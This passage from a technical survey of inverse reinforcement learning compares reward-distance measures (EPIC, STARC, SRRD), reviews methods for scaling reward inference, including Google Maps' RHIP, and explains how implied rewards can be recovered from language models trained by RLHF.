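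Any other distance with both bounds must also agree with STARC distances up to constant factors. These results settle which pairs of rewards are at distance zero and how regret scales with distance, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have essentially settled how to measure the difference between rewards. In practice, however, the constant factors matter, because two STARC distances can disagree about which of two recovered rewards is closer to the true one, and the theory gives no basis for choosing between them.

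Experiments show that the choice of distance measure matters. Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards, using randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions. They computed how well each measure correlated with the regret of an agent that follows the optimal policy for the wrong reward.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
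| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, Euclidean lengths | 0.856 |
| STARC, sums of absolute values | 0.873 |
| EPIC's canonical form, with maximum norms in place of Euclidean lengths | 0.052 |

STARC's canonical form beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 combinations of the other two steps. The test somewhat favours STARC, because the regret came from one environment with known dynamics, which EPIC ignores by design. EPIC therefore gave equal weight to transitions that could never happen in that environment.

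### The dispute over EPIC's guarantee

Skalse and colleagues also prove that EPIC provides neither of their two bounds. It lacks the upper bound because its guarantee is proportional to the size of the reward, which can be enormous even if all policies earn almost the same return.

For example, take two rewards that both give 100 for pressing "stay" in A and landing in B, which never happens in the original two-state world. The first also gives 1 for each step in B, and the second gives 1 for each step in A. They rank all policies in opposite orders, but the shared 100 dominates the correlation. Their EPIC distance is 0.009 if the sample covers all eight combinations. It is only 0.016 even if the sample covers just the four possible steps, because the canonical form still averages over the impossible one. The guarantee of Gleave and colleagues holds, but it allows a loss of up to 77 in a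 world where the largest possible loss is 1.

The lower bound fails because EPIC does not remove differences due to successor redistribution. As a result, every environment has some rewards that rank all policies identically but are a positive EPIC distance apart.

Gleave and colleagues had already argued that no distance can give a lower bound on regret for arbitrary environments. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same and regret is zero, however different the rewards. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment in advance. If actions don't affect the next state in that environment, STARC gives a distance of zero between any two rewards that depend only on the state. That zero doesn't limit regret if the agent later moves to an environment where its actions matter.

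Skalse and colleagues reply that the user can compute the distance with the dynamics of the new environment. This works in the two-state world, where the shaped reward written on state and action is at distance 0 originally and 0.85 after the buttons are swapped. But the user has to know about the swap, or at least be able to sample from the new environment.

STARC is the better distance for an environment that the user can name and sample from, and a user who expects several possible changes to the environment can compute it for each one. EPIC can reveal problems that would arise from changes nobody has listed, but only if the recovered reward is meaningful on steps outside its training data, and a neural network's reward usually isn't.

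### When most steps are missing from the data

In practice, the true reward may exist only as values logged along trajectories, so its value is unavailable for any transition outside the log. In a 10 × 10 grid, an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions, while EPIC's canonical form averages over at least 10,000. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, measured the effect of missing transitions in a world with eight states. They shaped a constant reward at random 1,000 times and computed the canonical value of one transition each time. Shaping should not change this value, and it did not when the data included every transition. The standard deviation of the estimates was 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

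The sparsity resilient reward distance (SRRD) takes averages over consecutive steps in the data. This leaves some shaping behind, so the formula includes four more averages to cancel it. In the worst case, the remaining shaping error is half of DARD's and a third of EPIC's. The proof assumes that the data contain nearly all steps that follow the ordinary dynamics, so the only missing steps are the unnatural pairings that each formula creates.

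Nyanhongo and colleagues then used the distances to identify agents. They gathered trajectories from agents with different policies, computed several rewards for each agent, and hid the agent labels on some of those rewards. A nearest-neighbour classifier assigned each unlabelled reward to the agent whose known rewards were closest. The table shows its accuracy for two of the seven domains, StarCraft II (a video game) and MIMIC-IV (anonymised records of emergency and intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital).

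| Domain | Source of the reward | No canonical form | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | Game score | 65.5% | 67.4% | 69.5% | 76.5% |
| StarCraft II | Maximum entropy IRL | 72.3% | 74.1% | 73.9% | 74.8% |
| StarCraft II | Adversarial IRL | 75.1% | 75.3% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| MIMIC-IV | Hand-written, randomly shaped | 53.5% | 56.5% | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| MIMIC-IV | Maximum entropy IRL | 57.8% | 59.1% | 53.9% | 60.2% |
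| MIMIC-IV | Adversarial IRL | 56.5% | 60.7% | 57.6% | 63.3% |

Across seven domains and four kinds of reward, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 cases and than DARD in 24. For rewards recovered by IRL, though, it was often only two or three points more accurate than comparing the rewards without a canonical form. Identifying the agent is also an easier test than measuring closeness to the true reward, because a log-policy reward, which describes an agent's behavior but not its goals, would still identify the agent well.

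Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of these tests because its canonical form requires the value of a policy. In a large environment, estimating that value means training a neural network, which brings back some of the computation that reward distances were meant to avoid. This takes less computation than retraining a policy, since the same fixed policy is used for every reward, but each reward still needs its own value estimate.

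### Doing without the true reward

All these distances require a true reward, as does training and scoring a policy, so they are mainly useful for simulated benchmarks. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, reports EPIC distances for simulated robots whose rewards are known.

Because EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, a stand-in reward can partly make up for not knowing the true one. Gleave and colleagues suggest training the stand-in once on a large set of human data and comparing all later methods with it. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, a recovered reward within 0.1 of the stand-in is within 0.15 of the true reward, but someone still has to establish the 0.05 bound. Gleave and colleagues also suggest comparing recovered rewards with each other and trusting the largest cluster, but methods that share a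 wrong behavioural model would also produce rewards that cluster together.

Human judgements can also replace the true reward. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a model that matches images to text could score a simulated humanoid's poses. People labelled whether images showed the pose, and the EPIC distance between the model's scores and these labels tracked how well the trained policies performed. This is possible because people can see whether a humanoid is kneeling and answer yes or no, which they can seldom do for the trade-offs in a driver's reward.

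*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) asks people to rank trajectories and checks whether the reward ranks them the same way. The resulting score, the trajectory alignment coefficient, runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives it for a set of pairs as

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs ordered the same way by the person and the reward, and Q is the number ordered in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient can be computed without the true reward, but it covers only the trajectories people ranked. Those trajectories should also start in the same state, because shaping changes each return by the potential of the starting state and could otherwise reverse their order.

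### Is the worst case the right standard?

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of regret is fairly strong. For example, an agent that maximises the reward with penalties of 1 and 10 for wrong actions goes to B and stays there, so it loses nothing, yet that reward's STARC distance to the true reward is 0.46.

The distance is that large because the recovered reward does not correctly rank some policies an agent might pass through on the way to the best one. Starting from A, a policy that heads for B but leaves it on two steps in nine has a true return of 0.9. Under the recovered reward, it scores exactly as high as a policy that never leaves A, whose true return is zero. An agent could therefore switch from the first policy to the second without losing any recovered reward, while losing 90% of the highest possible true return.

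Only an agent with a suboptimal policy could make this switch, and the theorem does not show that real learning algorithms tend to make the worst switch available. Skalse and colleagues suggest that a weaker definition could permit more lenient distances, but nobody has yet proposed a definition that reflects how learning algorithms improve a policy.

### Estimates in large environments

A computer can calculate these distances exactly in small environments. Elsewhere, it has to estimate them from samples, and the estimates can be far off. Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance on Reacher without halving it, so opposite rewards should be 2 apart.

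| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| Shaped version (actual distance 0) | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a weaker second target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward (actual distance 2) | 1.71 |

The estimated distances put the rewards in the right order, which Skalse and colleagues consider enough for ranking them. But a researcher who estimated a recovered reward's distance at 0.9 could not tell whether the reward was perfect or seriously wrong, and the bounds on regret apply to the actual distance rather than the estimate. The proofs also cover only finite environments, and Reacher is continuous.

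A large recent test found almost no correlation between distance and performance. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied rewards that language models write as code and revise after seeing how trained policies behave. It measured the EPIC distance between these rewards and the ones supplied with 14 simulated robot tasks. Most of the rewards were much closer to the supplied ones than random rewards were. On ten manipulation tasks, their distances were around 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On the other four tasks, most of them locomotion, they were 0.3 to 0.45, compared with 0.74. Within a task, however, the correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 for the first group and +0.08 for the second.

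Several explanations are possible besides a fault in EPIC. The study kept only the best reward from each round, which left little variation for a distance to predict. The benchmark scored the manipulation tasks by the share of successful episodes, while the supplied reward was a hand-made guide towards success, so a reward could differ from the guide and still work well for the task. The sample also consisted of only 1,024 steps by a competent policy, and the mirage reward looked perfect under similarly narrow coverage. Repeating the measurement with a broader sample and scoring the policies by the supplied reward would distinguish between these explanations with little extra work.

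## The cost of inferring rewards in large environments

Most of the theorems so far apply to worlds small enough to write out as a table of states. A robot arm or a national road network has far too many states for that. IRL needs a lot of computation there, because the inner loop solves a planning problem for every guess at the reward, and it may also need many more demonstrations. Researchers have found ways to reduce both, but the resulting methods usually lose the guarantee that the result is close to the demonstrator's reward, and some don't return a usable reward at all.

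### Why planning dominates the cost

The standard way to plan is to sweep through the states repeatedly, updating each state's value from the values of the states it can lead to. Rawat and Rust estimate that one sweep takes about kS² operations for S states and k actions, or fewer if each action can lead to only a few states. Each sweep multiplies the remaining error by the discount factor or less, so at a discount factor of 0.99, cutting the error a thousandfold can take about 690 sweeps. An IRL method that tries 1,000 rewards and plans from scratch for each can then need about 690,000 sweeps.

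The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of variables. A robot arm with three joints has six state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. If each variable can take 20 values, the arm has 64 million states, and an arm with seven joints has about 1.6 billion billion.

A cleverer planning algorithm cannot remove this problem in general. Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 theorem by Chow and Tsitsiklis about problems with m continuous state variables and n continuous action variables. In the worst case, the number of operations that any algorithm needs to compute the values to within ε grows at least as fast as

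1 / ((1 − γ)ε)^(2m + n)

For the three-jointed arm with one motor per joint, the exponent is 15, so halving the allowed error multiplies the bound by about 33,000. Real tasks are often much easier than the worst case, and neural networks can exploit this, but nobody can guarantee in advance that they will.

### Avoiding a full solution for every guess

A small change to the reward usually changes the best policy only slightly, so a method can improve the old policy a little instead of planning again from scratch. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of methods that alternate one round of policy improvement with one change to the reward. It also gives a rule for choosing reward changes that never make the fit to the demonstrations worse. The proof assumes an exact policy for the current reward,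 which is impractical to compute in a large environment.

Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2016, estimates the current reward's predictions from sampled trajectories. In a deterministic environment, the maximum entropy model gives each trajectory a probability proportional to exp(total reward). If the samples come from another distribution q, the method weights each one by exp(total reward)/q and uses the weighted average in place of the planning calculation.

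The weights are useful only if the sampler behaves roughly as the model predicts. Suppose the sampler presses the two buttons in the two-state world at random for 100 steps, while the model heads for B 62% of the time. The weights then vary so much that 1,000 random sequences carry about as much information as three from the model's policy. Guided cost learning therefore keeps training the sampler on the current reward, a few steps at a time. It returns an explicit reward, often a neural network, which a user can apply elsewhere. The network's values are arbitrary wherever neither the demonstrations nor the samples reached.

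Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), by Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon (2016), uses its classifier's output as a temporary reward. In the two-state world, suppose the policy starts by choosing at random and the demonstrator heads for B 62% of the time. If the score is the logarithm of how many times as often the demonstrator takes a step as the policy does, a perfect classifier gives 0.13 for moving out of A, −0.37 for staying there, 0.44 for staying in B and −0.06 for leaving. Training on these scores moves the policy toward the demonstrator's behaviour. Once the two match, all four scores are zero, so GAIL leaves no usable reward, although it can copy behaviour in high-dimensional tasks with little compute. Adversarial IRL adds the structure needed to keep a portable reward, under the restrictions described earlier.

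IQ-Learn, by Divyansh Garg and colleagues (2021), trains neither a classifier nor a separate policy. It learns the soft Q-values directly and reads both the policy and the reward off them, using R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected V(s′)). Apart from a regularisation term, it looks for the Q-values that maximise the demonstrator's recovered return minus the value of the starting state:

average of ∑ γᵗ [ Q(sₜ, aₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁) ] − V(s₀)

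Along any path, the V terms cancel as shaping terms do, which leaves ∑ γᵗ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)]. With α = 1, this is the discounted log-probability of the demonstrator's actions, so without regularisation IQ-Learn is behaviour cloning with less weight on later steps. Adding the same number to all the Q-values in a state reshapes the reward but leaves the objective unchanged. The regularisation therefore determines which shaped version is learned, but it uses no information about which one the demonstrator cares about. Chen, Zou and colleagues also warn that learning the reward and the dynamics as a single function makes the reward less reliable when the dynamics change.

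In 2023, Gokul Swamy and colleagues instead reduced the amount of exploration needed. In a corridor of 20 rooms, each with two doors, where a wrong door ends the attempt, a learner that chooses at random reaches the end about once in a million attempts. If it can start from states the demonstrator visited, it can practise the last room first, then the one before it, and face only two options each time. The search then no longer grows exponentially with the number of rooms, but the method requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state. A learner that practises only from the demonstrator's states may also not learn to recover from its own mistakes. The method still produces a reward, but starting from the demonstrator's states doesn't help identify which of the equivalent rewards is the right one.

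### Estimating the reward from recordings alone

Researchers studying patients or bus companies have no simulator to train in. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) presents GLADIUS, which works from recorded steps without estimating the transition probabilities. It trains a network whose Q-values predict the demonstrator's choices well and satisfy the soft Q-value formula for a reference action with a known reward. The choices determine the differences between Q-values within a state, and the reference action determines their level. The rewards of the other actions then follow from the same formula.

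Random outcomes make the formula hard to check from recordings. Suppose the discount is 0.5 and an action has a reward of 0 and is equally likely to lead to a state with value 1 or a state with value 3. Its correct Q-value is 1. But a recorded step shows only one of the outcomes, so the formula gives either 0.5 or 1.5, and the squared error is 0.25 even though the Q-value is right. A network trained to reduce this error would wrongly move the values of the two next states closer together. GLADIUS trains a second network to predict the average next value, here 2, and uses it to subtract the part of the error that is due to chance.

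Kang and colleagues prove that training converges to the best Q-values instead of getting stuck at a poor solution. The error from stopping early shrinks with the fourth root of the number of training steps under favourable constants, and the error from limited data shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Halving both errors takes 16 times as much training and four times as much data.

The experiments use Rust's bus-engine problem, in which a manager decides when to replace an engine whose maintenance cost rises with mileage. They make the problem larger by adding random variables that affect neither the costs nor the mileage, and the methods are given no information that these variables are irrelevant. The table shows the average percentage error in the reward recovered from records of 1,000 simulated buses.

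| Irrelevant variables added | GLADIUS | IQ-Learn | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 113% | 72% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 192% | 171% |
| 20 | 6.1% | 180% | 180% |
| 100 | 11.4% | 321% | 289% |

With no added variables, GLADIUS was slightly more accurate than Rust's original method (0.7%), even though that method was given the transition probabilities and the form of the reward. The other two methods had such large errors that an economist could not use their inferred rewards to estimate maintenance costs. They may still have predicted the manager's choices well, because the measure counts harmless shaping as error.

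With 100 extra variables, there are about 10¹³⁰ possible states, but only the 20 mileages matter. The test is therefore good evidence that GLADIUS can learn to ignore irrelevant information, but little evidence about whether it could recover a reward that depended on 100 variables. The average also gives more weight to common situations. In one sample, about 70% of the decisions to keep an engine came at the lowest mileage and none came at a mileage of 9 or 10, where the estimated reward was off by about 6%.

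The convergence theorem does not cover the largest experiment either, although GLADIUS worked well there. The theorem requires that small changes to the network's parameters can adjust its Q-values independently at every state and action in the data, so the network needs at least as many parameters as there are Q-values. The training data contain about 80,000 distinct states with two actions each, or about 160,000 Q-values. A network with two hidden layers of ten units, the size Kang and colleagues used, has about 1,200 parameters if each variable enters as one number.

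GenPQR, the three-step method of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, never searches for the best policy, and its Q-value calculation is a linear problem. An analyst can try another normalisation by keeping the policy estimate and repeating only the later steps. However, the method uses the logarithm of the action probabilities, which makes it sensitive to errors in estimating rare actions. If an action occurs once in 1,000 steps but a small sample shows it twice as often, its log-policy reward rises by 0.69. Skilled demonstrators rarely take bad actions, so their data provide the least information about how bad those actions are.

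The loop-free method of Chen and colleagues, LFIRL, is designed for continuous actions such as steering angles. It first trains a diffusion policy, a network that starts with random noise and repeatedly corrects it until it resembles the demonstrator's actions. The corrections give the slope of the log-probability with respect to the action, which for an MCE demonstrator is the slope of the soft Q-value divided by α. For example, if a driver's steering angle in some situation is normally distributed around 10 degrees, the Q-value is a parabola with its peak at 10 degrees. The slopes don't determine the height of the parabola, so LFIRL has to choose an offset for each state.

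LFIRL trains each component once and was two to three times faster than the fastest competing method in most of its tests. This speedup is useful, but a constant factor does not change how running time grows with the size of the problem. The learned reward is explicit and can be reused, though it depends on an arbitrary choice of offsets.

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to infer many people's rewards at once. It assumes that everyone in the same environment chooses according to a personal mixture of a few shared patterns. With k patterns and N people, the method solves k reward-recovery problems instead of N and mixes the results. In the paper's experiments, running time grew in proportion to N^0.21, so doubling the number of people added about 16%. With 128 people, the method was up to 13 times faster than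 running GenPQR separately for each. Because the patterns are shared, one commuter's records need not include every station, as long as other people's records cover the missing ones.

The speed comes partly from an approximation that skips a correction for each person. Tran and colleagues report that this has little or no effect on the recovered rewards. If their assumptions are right, the rewards can be reused in a changed environment, but the assumption that the same normalisation is true of everyone is demanding. If the analyst sets the reward for staying at home to zero, it must actually be zero both for people who love being at home and for people who hate it. Predicting how commuters would respond to a closed line still requires planning separately for each reward, because the best policy for a mixture of rewards is generally not a mixture of the best policies.

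### How much data a large state space requires

The number of queries needed to estimate the feasible reward set grows with the number of states, according to the lower bound of Metelli and colleagues. In ordinary reinforcement learning, researchers avoid this growth by assuming a linear structure, in which the transition probabilities and the reward are weighted sums of d known features, so that the amount of data needed depends on d. Filippo Lazzati and colleagues showed in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) that, even under this assumption, the number of queries needed to estimate the feasible set still grows with the number of states.

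*Reward Compatibility*, the longer 2025 version of that work, gives a proof using a one-step task with S possible states and two actions. The first action has reward θ in every state, between −1 and 1, and the second has reward 0. If an optimal demonstrator takes the first action everywhere, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If it takes the second action in just one state and the first in all the others, both actions must be equally good, so θ must be 0. An observer who has checked all but one of a million states and seen only the first action still cannot tell whether the feasible set is a whole interval or a single point. The linear structure restricts the environment and the reward but not the demonstrator's choices among equally good actions, so the observer needs at least S queries.

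This failure depends on treating a tiny inconsistency as a complete refutation. If θ is 1, all states are equally likely and the demonstrator takes the wrong action in one state out of a million, it loses only a millionth of a point on average. *Reward Compatibility* replaces the yes-or-no test with a measure of this loss. For an optimal demonstrator with policy π, the non-compatibility of a reward r is

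C(r) = J*(r) − J(π, r)

where J*(r) is the highest expected return any policy can achieve under r, and J(π, r) is the demonstrator's expected return under r. The feasible set consists of the rewards for which C(r) = 0. If the demonstrator is known to lose between L and U under its own reward, the measure becomes the distance from J*(r) − J(π, r) to the interval [L, U]. The paper works with tasks of fixed length, but the definition also makes sense for discounted returns. The table applies it to a demonstrator in the two-state world who starts in A, goes to B and stays there.

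| Candidate reward per step | Best possible return | Demonstrator's return | Non-compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in A, 1 in B (true) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 in both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 in A, 0.50 in B | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 in A, 0 in B | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The accompanying algorithm, CATY-IRL, checks a candidate reward supplied by the user instead of listing all compatible rewards. It estimates the candidate's non-compatibility and compares it with a threshold. To estimate the demonstrator's return, it averages the candidate reward over the recordings. To estimate the best possible return, it explores the environment beforehand so that it can plan for any reward.

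Averaging over recordings is cheap because its accuracy does not depend on the number of states. Suppose a task lasts 20 steps, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the user wants non-compatibility to within 1 with 95% confidence. About 3,500 demonstrations are enough to judge one reward, and about 9,000 are enough for 1,000 rewards. Under the linear assumption, the number of exploratory runs grows in proportion to

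H⁵d(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

up to logarithmic factors, where H is the length of the task and δ the permitted probability of failure. The number of states does not appear.

The algorithm checks whether the demonstrator does well under a candidate reward (low non-compatibility), which is easier than identifying the demonstrator's reward. A reward of zero everywhere passes every threshold. Users of a reward usually need an agent trained on it to do well under the true reward, and passing a threshold does not ensure this. The third reward in the table passes a threshold of 0.01, yet an agent trained on it never leaves A and gets a true return of 0.

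Recordings alone may not even determine non-compatibility. Suppose a demonstrator always stays in A, and nobody in the data ever pressed "move" there. A reward of 1 in B then has a non-compatibility of 1 if "move" leads to B and 0 if it does nothing. More recordings of the same kind would never reveal what "move" does. *Reward Compatibility* proposes reporting the best and worst values consistent with the data, but its offline guarantees cover only small, finite worlds.

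Predicting the demonstrator's behaviour takes less data than describing every possible reward. For MCE methods whose reward is a weighted sum of features, earlier bounds on the excess prediction error shrank with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so making the bound ten times smaller took 100 times as many demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that ten times as many are enough. Their bound allows infinitely many states, does not require the demonstrator to visit them all, and holds even when no reward in the class explains the behaviour exactly. They also show that, in deterministic environments where some reward in the class is correct, no method can reduce the squared error in the weights at a faster rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

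Chance outcomes can distort the inferred reward. If "move" reaches B half the time but happens to succeed in six of ten recorded attempts, a method that matches feature counts will infer a stronger preference for B from the extra time spent there. Maximum likelihood avoids this because it uses only the choices, but its objective can have several local optima. Matching feature counts is a convex problem, so any local optimum is also the global one, and the effect of luck averages out as the data grow.

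These rates are in terms of the number of demonstrations and don't include computation. The method in the theorem still has to solve the inner-loop problem, because evaluating its objective for a single set of weights requires the value of the best MCE policy.

### Google Maps

The largest test of IRL on real behaviour avoided most of these difficulties by using the structure of roads. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) used a road network with 200 million states, one for each road segment, and 110 million training trips from a two-week period.

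In their model, a turn always leads where the driver expects, there is no discounting, and each trip ends at a known destination. A plan is then just a route, and Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, can find the best one without hundreds of sweeps. Their method, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), combines this cheap calculation with the more expensive MCE model:

1. Find the best route to the destination from every segment under the current reward, using Dijkstra's algorithm.
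2. Starting from the values of these routes, perform H rounds of the soft value update.
3. Build a policy that chooses turns at random, with the resulting probabilities, for H steps and then follows the best route.
4. At each point on the driver's actual route, compare the segments this policy would use with those it would use after first taking the driver's turn.
5. Adjust the reward to favour the segments that appear more often after the driver's turn.

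With H unlimited, the method is maximum entropy IRL with a better starting point. With H = 0, it is essentially maximum margin planning, an older method that assumes drivers take the best route. H = 10 gave the best results and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people weigh many options nearby and simplify the rest of the trip.

Limiting the horizon also prevents a numerical failure. Maximum entropy IRL sums the weights of all possible routes, including those with loops. If a driver can circle either of two blocks at a cost of c per lap, there are 2ⁿ ways to drive n laps, each with weight exp(−cn), and the sum is infinite unless c exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. Barnes and colleagues saw sudden jumps in the training error when costs came close to zero.

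Most of the remaining reductions in computation came from engineering. The team divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each in parallel. They also merged segments that had only one way out and split up junctions with unusually many exits, which made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no loss of accuracy. The final worldwide model took 1.4 GPU-years to train, spread over many machines.

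The table shows how often the predicted car route exactly matched the driver's in nine test cities. For comparison, the fastest route matched 40.3% of the time, and the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties matched 42.7%.

| Reward model | Parameters worldwide | Maximum margin planning | Maximum entropy IRL | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of road features | 3,900 | 42.4% | 45.2% | 45.5% |
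| Neural network | 144,000 | 42.4% | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Separate adjustment for every segment | 360 million | 48.5% | 49.2% | 49.3% |
| Network and adjustments together | 360 million | 46.8% | 50.1% | 50.3% |

The choice of reward model mattered much more than the choice between RHIP and maximum entropy IRL. Worldwide, RHIP matched 49.6% of car routes, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned penalties, which is the reported 16% gain. The overlap between predicted and actual routes, a less strict measure, rose only from 69% to 72%. The 24% gain for two-wheelers covers only some regions because Google lacked two-wheeler data for the rest.

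The objective also made the problem easier, because the system only has to choose the route a driver would choose and can use any of the equivalent rewards. Learning rewards was still worthwhile, since one set of segment rewards serves every destination. Google can store these rewards and run a fast route search for each request, whereas a cloned policy would need to learn separate behaviour for each destination.

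It is less clear that the 360 million adjustments describe what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large bonus for that segment. The bonus improves the directions, but it corrects a map error rather than reflecting a preference among drivers. Other adjustments may similarly reflect local habits. When Barnes and colleagues applied the reward from one region to another, accuracy fell, which could mean that preferences differ between places or that part of each reward is specific to the local data.

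Nothing larger seems to have appeared since, and researchers have tested the newer methods described above only on much smaller problems.

### What scaling still requires

Guarantees for neural networks should cover networks of the size people train. The GLADIUS theorem requires at least one parameter for every Q-value in the data, and the fast rates apply to weighted sums of fixed features. A more useful theorem would bound the regret of an agent trained on the recovered reward, including the error from imperfect planning. Experiments could use large problems in which many variables affect the reward, unlike the bus test, which used irrelevant variables.

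The shortcut that made reward inference practical for Google Maps doesn't work when outcomes are random. A driver who avoids a road that is usually fast but sometimes blocked is choosing under uncertainty, and the best plan may depend on what the driver finds on the way. Barnes and colleagues used fixed travel-time predictions, which leave out this uncertainty. They point out that RHIP can work in other environments if a planner can supply, with little computation, the starting values that Dijkstra's algorithm provides for roads. Nobody has such a planner for most problems in robotics or patient care.

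Google could use road closures and new roads to test whether a reward learned at this scale can be reused. It could fit the reward to trips from before a change, then predict the routes people take once they are used to the change. A newly built road has no trips in the training data, so its segments would have no adjustments of their own, and the prediction would depend on the shared features. If the 360-million-parameter model lost its advantage over the 3,900-parameter one on trips near the change, that would suggest the adjustments mostly record habits and map errors. Only Google or a company with similar data could run this test, because privacy rules prevent Google from releasing the trips.

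## Inferring the objectives of language models

Researchers can query a language model as often as they like, and if they trained it themselves, they know the reward they used. Neither is true of human demonstrators, so language models are a good way to test whether IRL recovers the right reward. Some researchers also hope to apply IRL to finished models to find objectives that nobody meant to train.

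### Text as a decision process

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. Rewards are usually not discounted, and the process stops when the model writes an end marker.

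These dynamics remove several of the earlier problems. An observer has no transition probabilities to estimate, and successor redistribution has no effect because each action has only one outcome. Only potential shaping remains. Because text only grows, exactly one path leads to each state, so two rewards differ by shaping exactly when their totals differ by the same amount for every complete response to a prompt. An observer who knows the noise level can infer from behaviour how much better one response is than another, but not which tokens account for the difference.

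The difficulty is the number of states. A 20-step walk through the two-state world, written as a string of letters, can take more than a million forms. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens, so no method can plan over all of them.

Developers often train a model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's comparisons of responses, then train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. With a penalty weight of α, the best policy for a prompt x and response y is

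π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/α) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the maximum causal entropy (MCE) model again, with a penalty for leaving π₀ in place of the bonus for randomness. Solving for the reward gives

R(x, y) = α log [π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + α log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt. An observer who can read both models' probabilities can therefore calculate the reward up to a constant for each prompt, if training reached the best policy.

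Suppose a program writes 20 letters, choosing A and B equally often at first, and is trained with a reward of 1 for each B and α = 1. It ends up writing B 73% of the time. The log-ratio is 0.38 for each B and −0.62 for each A, which is 0.62 below the true reward in both cases. Every complete text therefore scores 12.4 too low, so the ranking of texts is still correct.

This calculation works for any model, as the log-policy reward does. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always optimal for some reward, though the reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved". A reward that fits a model's behaviour is therefore no evidence that the model has a goal.

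### Inverse reinforcement learning as a training method

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the next token of example responses, is behaviour cloning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes IRL as behaviour cloning with the added constraint that the policy must be optimal under some reward. Every language model is optimal under some reward, so the constraint matters only if the method also restricts the reward.

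Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote IQ-Learn as fine-tuning with one extra term. For each token, their method minimises

−log π(a | s) + λ [ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′) ]²

The expression in square brackets is, up to scale, the reward implied by the policy and the values V, so the extra term discourages large rewards.

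They tested this on T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters and on a PaLM 2 model, in summarisation, mathematics and translation. IRL gave slightly better task scores and more varied responses than ordinary fine-tuning. It also took little extra compute, because this version learns from the example texts alone. An update of the smallest T5 model took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for fine-tuning. Training on the model's own samples as well added 443 milliseconds per update and increased variety, but barely improved the scores. A model that can only add text cannot undo a mistake, so training on its own samples gives it little chance to learn how to recover.

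Nobody knows the true reward behind human-written text, so Wulfmeier and colleagues compared the recovered rewards with standard quality scores. The rank correlation was 0.64 on one measure of summary quality, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for mathematics. Rewards extracted from a model with ordinary fine-tuning had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. Such rewards mostly measure how predictable a text is. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that next-token training already implies such a reward if the training text is close to optimal. But *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) finds that using a model's confidence as its reward favours trivial text, much as the log-policy reward favours habitual behaviour.

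More recent work restricts the reward so that people can inspect it. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses eight measured properties of a response, including its length, its topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another model. A simple classifier learns which combinations distinguish the demonstrations from the model's own responses, and its output becomes the reward. The demonstrations came from GPT-5.1 rather than people.

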